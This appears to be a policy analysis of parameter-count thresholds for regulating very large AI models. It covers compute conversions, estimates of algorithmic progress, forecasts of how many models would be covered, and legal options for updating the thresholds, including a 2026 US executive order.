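To find the dense model that matches a compute threshold, divide the threshold by 120 and take the square root. For the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives

N = √(10²⁶ ÷ 120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹

or 0.91 trillion parameters. The table also converts thresholds for sparse models, assuming 20 tokens per active parameter. All sizes are total parameters.

| Training compute | Dense model | Sparse model, 10% active | Sparse model, 3.7% active (like Kimi K3) |
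|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 0.29 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | 0.91 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 25 trillion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 29 trillion | 78 trillion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.1 trillion | 91 trillion | 246 trillion |

For dense models, a threshold in this range would be far laxer than those in current law. Ten trillion parameters correspond to 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 120 times the American threshold and 1,200 times the EU's. One hundred trillion correspond to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

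A sparse model takes much less compute to train than a dense one with the same number of parameters. A ten-trillion-parameter model with Kimi K3's proportions has about 371 billion active parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per active parameter takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the American threshold. A ten-trillion line could therefore be 120 times laxer than American law for a dense model and six times stricter for this sparse one.

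The figures for sparse models are less certain because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, and developers of sparse models may well use more data. At 100 tokens per active parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP would train an 11-trillion-parameter model with Kimi K3's ratio of total to active parameters, so a ten-trillion line would nearly coincide with the American threshold.

### Lines at 10, 30 and 100 trillion

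None of these lines would clearly cover a language model on general release today. The costs below use the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations.

| Line | Compute for a dense model | Cost of the final run | Known models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $8.4 billion | Meta's 12-trillion recommendation model of 2021; the BaGuaLu and Persia capacity tests |
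| 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $76 billion | Only the largest BaGuaLu and Persia tests |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | $840 billion | Only BaGuaLu's 174-trillion test |

The choice between "ten trillion or more" and "more than ten trillion" affects a few models. M6-10T would meet only the first definition, as would ByteDance's unreleased model if it reaches its rumoured maximum.

Models of undisclosed size are a bigger problem for the lowest line. Li estimated the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at about 5.3 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, below the industry estimate of five trillion. He left out Google's Gemini 3 models because he had used one of them to calibrate his test. Each estimate could be off by a factor of about three, so either GPT-5.5 Pro or Fable 5 might exceed ten trillion, but neither is likely to reach 30 trillion. A 30-trillion line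 would avoid most disputes about existing models of undisclosed size because it would exempt nearly all of them.

Dense models may take years to reach even the lowest line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run at the end of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP and growth continued at that rate, developers could train a dense model with ten trillion parameters by about the end of 2028, 30 trillion in 2030 and 100 trillion in late 2031.

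Developers might run out of text before they could train the 30-trillion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 600 trillion tokens, twice the estimated world stock of usable text.

Sparse models could reach this range much sooner. Moonshot AI increased its total parameter count 2.7 times between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and two more increases of that size would take it to about 20 trillion. A ten-trillion line could therefore start to matter within a few model generations, while a 100-trillion line seems unlikely to matter before the 2030s. By then, the same parameter count may indicate a quite different level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each parameter.

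### The same ability from a smaller model

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly training was becoming more efficient. They adapted Chinchilla's formula so that each parameter and each token of training data could count for more in later years. The improvements combine as follows:

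1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_N is the time it takes for a parameter to become twice as effective, T_D is the equivalent time for a token, and T_C is the time in which the compute needed for a given performance halves. If T_N and T_D were each 16 months, for example, T_C would be eight months.

Ho and colleagues' preferred version put T_C at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounding this to eight months gives three halvings in two years, so a developer would need an eighth of the compute to reach the same performance. A dense model's size follows the square root of its compute, so a ten-trillion line would have to fall to

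10 trillion ÷ √8 ≈ 3.5 trillion

to cover the same ability. The confidence interval gives anything from about 1.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion.

This calculation assumes that developers use the savings to shrink the model and its training data equally. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that data may account for more of the savings. They attribute 6.4% of the progress between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 0.8% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets. If all the savings were in data, the model that reached a given ability with the least compute would have as many parameters as before but train on fewer tokens, so only the compute threshold would need to fall.

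The "densing law" is stated directly in terms of parameters and gives a much faster rate. It describes capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number the given model has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of two.

*Densing Law of LLMs* measured 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was almost three times as large and had come out four months earlier. The published version covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

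If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would increase 116-fold in two years. A ten-trillion line would then have to fall to about 86 billion parameters, close to the 80 billion that the Center for AI Policy apparently proposed in 2023. At four bits per parameter, an 86-billion-parameter model takes up 43 gigabytes, so two good home graphics cards could hold it.

There are several reasons not to write this rate into a law. The density calculation assumes that the reference model was trained on one trillion tokens, however many the model being measured was trained on. A small model trained on ten trillion tokens therefore gets a higher density partly because its developer used more compute, not because the training method improved. The researchers' own reference models had only five million to 828 million parameters, far below ten trillion, and they acknowledge that the growth rate depends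 on which tests and reference models they choose.

How quickly a parameter threshold would need to move also depends on the ability it targets. Li reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size, but found almost no such trend in factual recall. A threshold aimed at reasoning would therefore need to fall quickly, while one aimed at stored knowledge could stay where it was.

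### Newer estimates

Recent work has made the rate of algorithmic progress less certain. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind that estimate. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

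Most of the remaining gain seemed to come from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which most current language models use. The other was the move to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that these two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale.

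If the researchers are right, small developers have benefited less than the headline rate suggests, and a regulator could lower its threshold more slowly without missing many of those developers' models. However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results to much larger training runs.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho points to better training data as another explanation. Developers now filter their data heavily and add synthetic examples aimed at particular skills. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He doubts his own earlier method because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Correcting for that could make the growth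 rate up to nine times slower.

Evidence from real models supports at least a moderate rate of improvement. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies an improvement of two to five times a year. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion, so a threshold of 100 billion would cover GPT-3 but exempt the stronger model.

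Higher estimates mostly come from finding the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, then measuring how quickly that minimum falls. Using this method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but described the results as quite unreliable because there was so little data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis' index scores. Its figure of 60 is an average using weights the author chose for each level of ability, and the median was about 16.

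If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by g² over two years. The matching dense model then shrinks by a factor of g, so dividing ten trillion by the annual rate gives the new line:

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Ten-trillion line after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 3.5 trillion |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Two- to sixfold | 1.7 to 5 trillion |
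| Epoch AI | Tenfold (range 2 to 50) | 1 trillion (range 0.2 to 5 trillion) |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 0.6 trillion |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.17 trillion |

The lines in the table differ by a factor of up to 30 after only two years. The faster estimates also raise an enforcement problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. A parameter threshold would become hard to enforce even earlier, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Once the threshold fell to the size of models that people run at home, inspectors could no longer find the operators by looking for large data centres.

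### The same number of models

A government with a small staff might prefer to supervise a fixed number of models, which would require raising the line over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in proportions based on data from 2017 to 2023.

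| Threshold | Median forecast, end of 2026 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9 to 56 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 | 0 to 8 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are cumulative totals, so they include older models. They may be too low, because the database used to estimate them includes only notable models. Kumar and Manning checked that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data that included those years, so the check was not independent. The totals also don't show how many models a particular law would cover, since some developers will never offer their models in Europe or the United States.

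A regulator that could supervise about 25 models would need a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 and roughly 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. For dense models, a tenfold increase in compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters, so a ten-trillion-parameter threshold would rise to about 32 trillion over those two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would instead have to fall to 3.5 trillion, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate.

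Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the line is for before they choose how to move it. A rising line suits an early-warning system, because it keeps attention on the largest models. A falling line suits a rule meant to control a particular dangerous ability, but it covers more developers every year. Such a line might not need to fall as quickly as efficiency improves. If software companies use AI to fix security flaws before criminals find them, for instance, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous.

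A threshold meant to identify models that only large data centres can run should follow the price and capacity of computer memory, so neither approach suits it. The threshold would rise as ordinary computers became able to hold larger models.

### Leaving the number to the legislature

The simplest method is to write a number into the law and change the number by amendment when necessary. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a definition passed by a legislature has more democratic legitimacy than one written by an agency, and that opponents have fewer ways to challenge it in court. Companies also know that the number won't change without a public debate and a vote.

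The drawback is that a legislature may be slow to amend the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that takes three years to amend will be a thousand times too high in compute by the time it changes, or about 32 times too high in parameters for a dense model. A legislature could also amend the number for reasons mostly unrelated to risk, such as pressure from a company about to cross it.

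California's SB 53 adds a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, which must consider the law's definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Elected politicians get technical advice and keep the final decision. The legal risk is low because the department only recommends changes, but the legislature can ignore them. A stronger version could require the legislature to vote on each recommendation within a fixed time.

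### Giving an agency the power to change it

The EU has delegated more of the decision to the European Commission, which can amend the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This is faster than passing a new law, and the Commission has staff who follow the technology. The Commission could probably add a parameter count as a supplementary indicator, but replacing compute with one would be harder to defend, since the power is to adjust the existing test.

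A regulator with the power to change a threshold may not use it, as the Commission's hesitation over its compute threshold shows. Under the final version of California's failed SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but the original 10²⁶ figure would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. This default would have ensured that companies always had a rule to follow, although it could have become badly outdated.

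American federal agencies face more delay because they normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. Reaching the final rule can take from several months to several years. A White House review typically adds several more months for economically important rules. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Congress could also set a deadline or shorten the process for AI thresholds in advance.

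The agency would then have to defend its number in court. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves which interpretation is better.

A dispute about electric motors shows how a company could challenge a regulator's definition of a "super-large" AI model. A federal law regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the phrase to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011, partly because courts then deferred to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. If Congress regulated "super-large AI models" without saying who could define the term, a company with an 11-trillion-parameter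 model could make a similar argument, with a better chance of winning now that courts no longer defer in this way.

Congress could largely avoid this problem by explicitly telling an agency to set and update the number. Two other doctrines limit how broad that instruction can be. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency a meaningful principle to follow. This standard is currently easy to meet, but the Supreme Court may tighten it. The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

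The second doctrine matters most if the measure stops working. Suppose Congress lets an agency adjust a parameter threshold, and ten years later a new kind of AI achieves dangerous abilities with very few parameters. If the agency switched to capability tests, a court might find that Congress had authorised it only to change the number. Lawmakers who expect such a change should explicitly permit the agency to replace the measure and state the purpose that any replacement must serve.

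American controls on computer exports ran into a similar problem. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. These updates kept the number current for a while, but the unit itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

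### Lines that move automatically

A legislature could avoid both repeated votes and agency rulemaking by putting a schedule in the original law. The threshold might fall by 40% a year to keep pace with efficiency gains, or rise by 80% a year to keep the number of covered models steady. Developers could look up the threshold for any future date and plan accordingly. Small daily changes would prevent a rush to release models just before an annual change. The legal risk would be low because the legislature would choose the whole schedule.

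The difficulty is choosing the rate. Suppose lawmakers relied on the eight-month estimate, but the compute needed for a given ability actually fell tenfold a year. After four years, the schedule would have lowered a ten-trillion line to 1.25 trillion parameters, when it should have reached 0.1 trillion. An emergency power to change the schedule would help after a breakthrough, but it would bring back the legal questions about delegation. The schedule could instead follow a published index of AI efficiency, but if a private organisation compiled the index, companies could object that it was effectively writing the law.

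The threshold in an early version of SB 1047 moved automatically in a different way. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. This tied the law to a level of ability without requiring anyone to predict the rate of progress. A parameter version could compare new models with a ten-trillion-parameter model from 2026, but no developer has released one. The test would also be much less certain than a fixed count, because people could disagree about what performance a developer should have expected.

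A relative threshold would move with the largest existing model. In the rule Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest model at the start of each quarter, then cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about six to 35. This would give the regulator a much steadier workload than a fixed threshold would.

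Relative thresholds work less well with parameters, because the largest model would determine everyone else's obligations and might be secret. A one-tenth rule would set the line at 280 billion parameters if Kimi K3 were the benchmark, at 800 billion if it were Mythos 5, with its estimated eight trillion, and at 17.4 trillion if BaGuaLu's 174-trillion test counted. That last threshold would not clearly cover any of the best-known language models.

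Developers could also manipulate a relative line. A company could build an enormous sparse model, train it briefly and register it as the largest, which would raise the threshold for itself and its rivals. Doing the same under a compute-based rule would mean paying for a record-breaking training run. To prevent this, a parameter rule would have to exclude models trained with less than a minimum amount of compute, so it would still require measuring compute.

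Even honest developers don't always make each model larger than the last. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on later training of a smaller model. A relative line based on the largest model so far would stay high while newer, smaller models became more capable. Companies might also object in court that they could not know in advance which rules applied to them. Fixing the threshold at the start of each three-month period would partly answer that objection, but a training run can last longer than that.

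Regulators could instead base the line on which models they already understand. Under US chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and treats anything else as new. Similarly, an AI model could leave the strictest category once regulators had studied its abilities and risks. A parameter count could help identify models larger than any on the list, but an agency would still need a procedure for deciding when it knew enough about a model to add it.

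### Executive Order 14434

The United States may soon have another federal definition. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term currently has the same legal meaning as the old one. It therefore covers small models as well as the most powerful ones.

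The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a draft legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The draft must consider whether the new definition should change, extend or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. The order doesn't specify whether the draft will be public, so the adviser could have met the deadline without publishing it. Only Congress can change the legal definition.

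The order, as Arnold & Porter describes it, does not call for a parameter count. If Congress put one in the new definition, the number could affect every law that relies on the current meaning of artificial intelligence, including laws unrelated to the largest models. A separate definition of "super-large model" would be safer, because Congress could update it without changing the scope of those laws.
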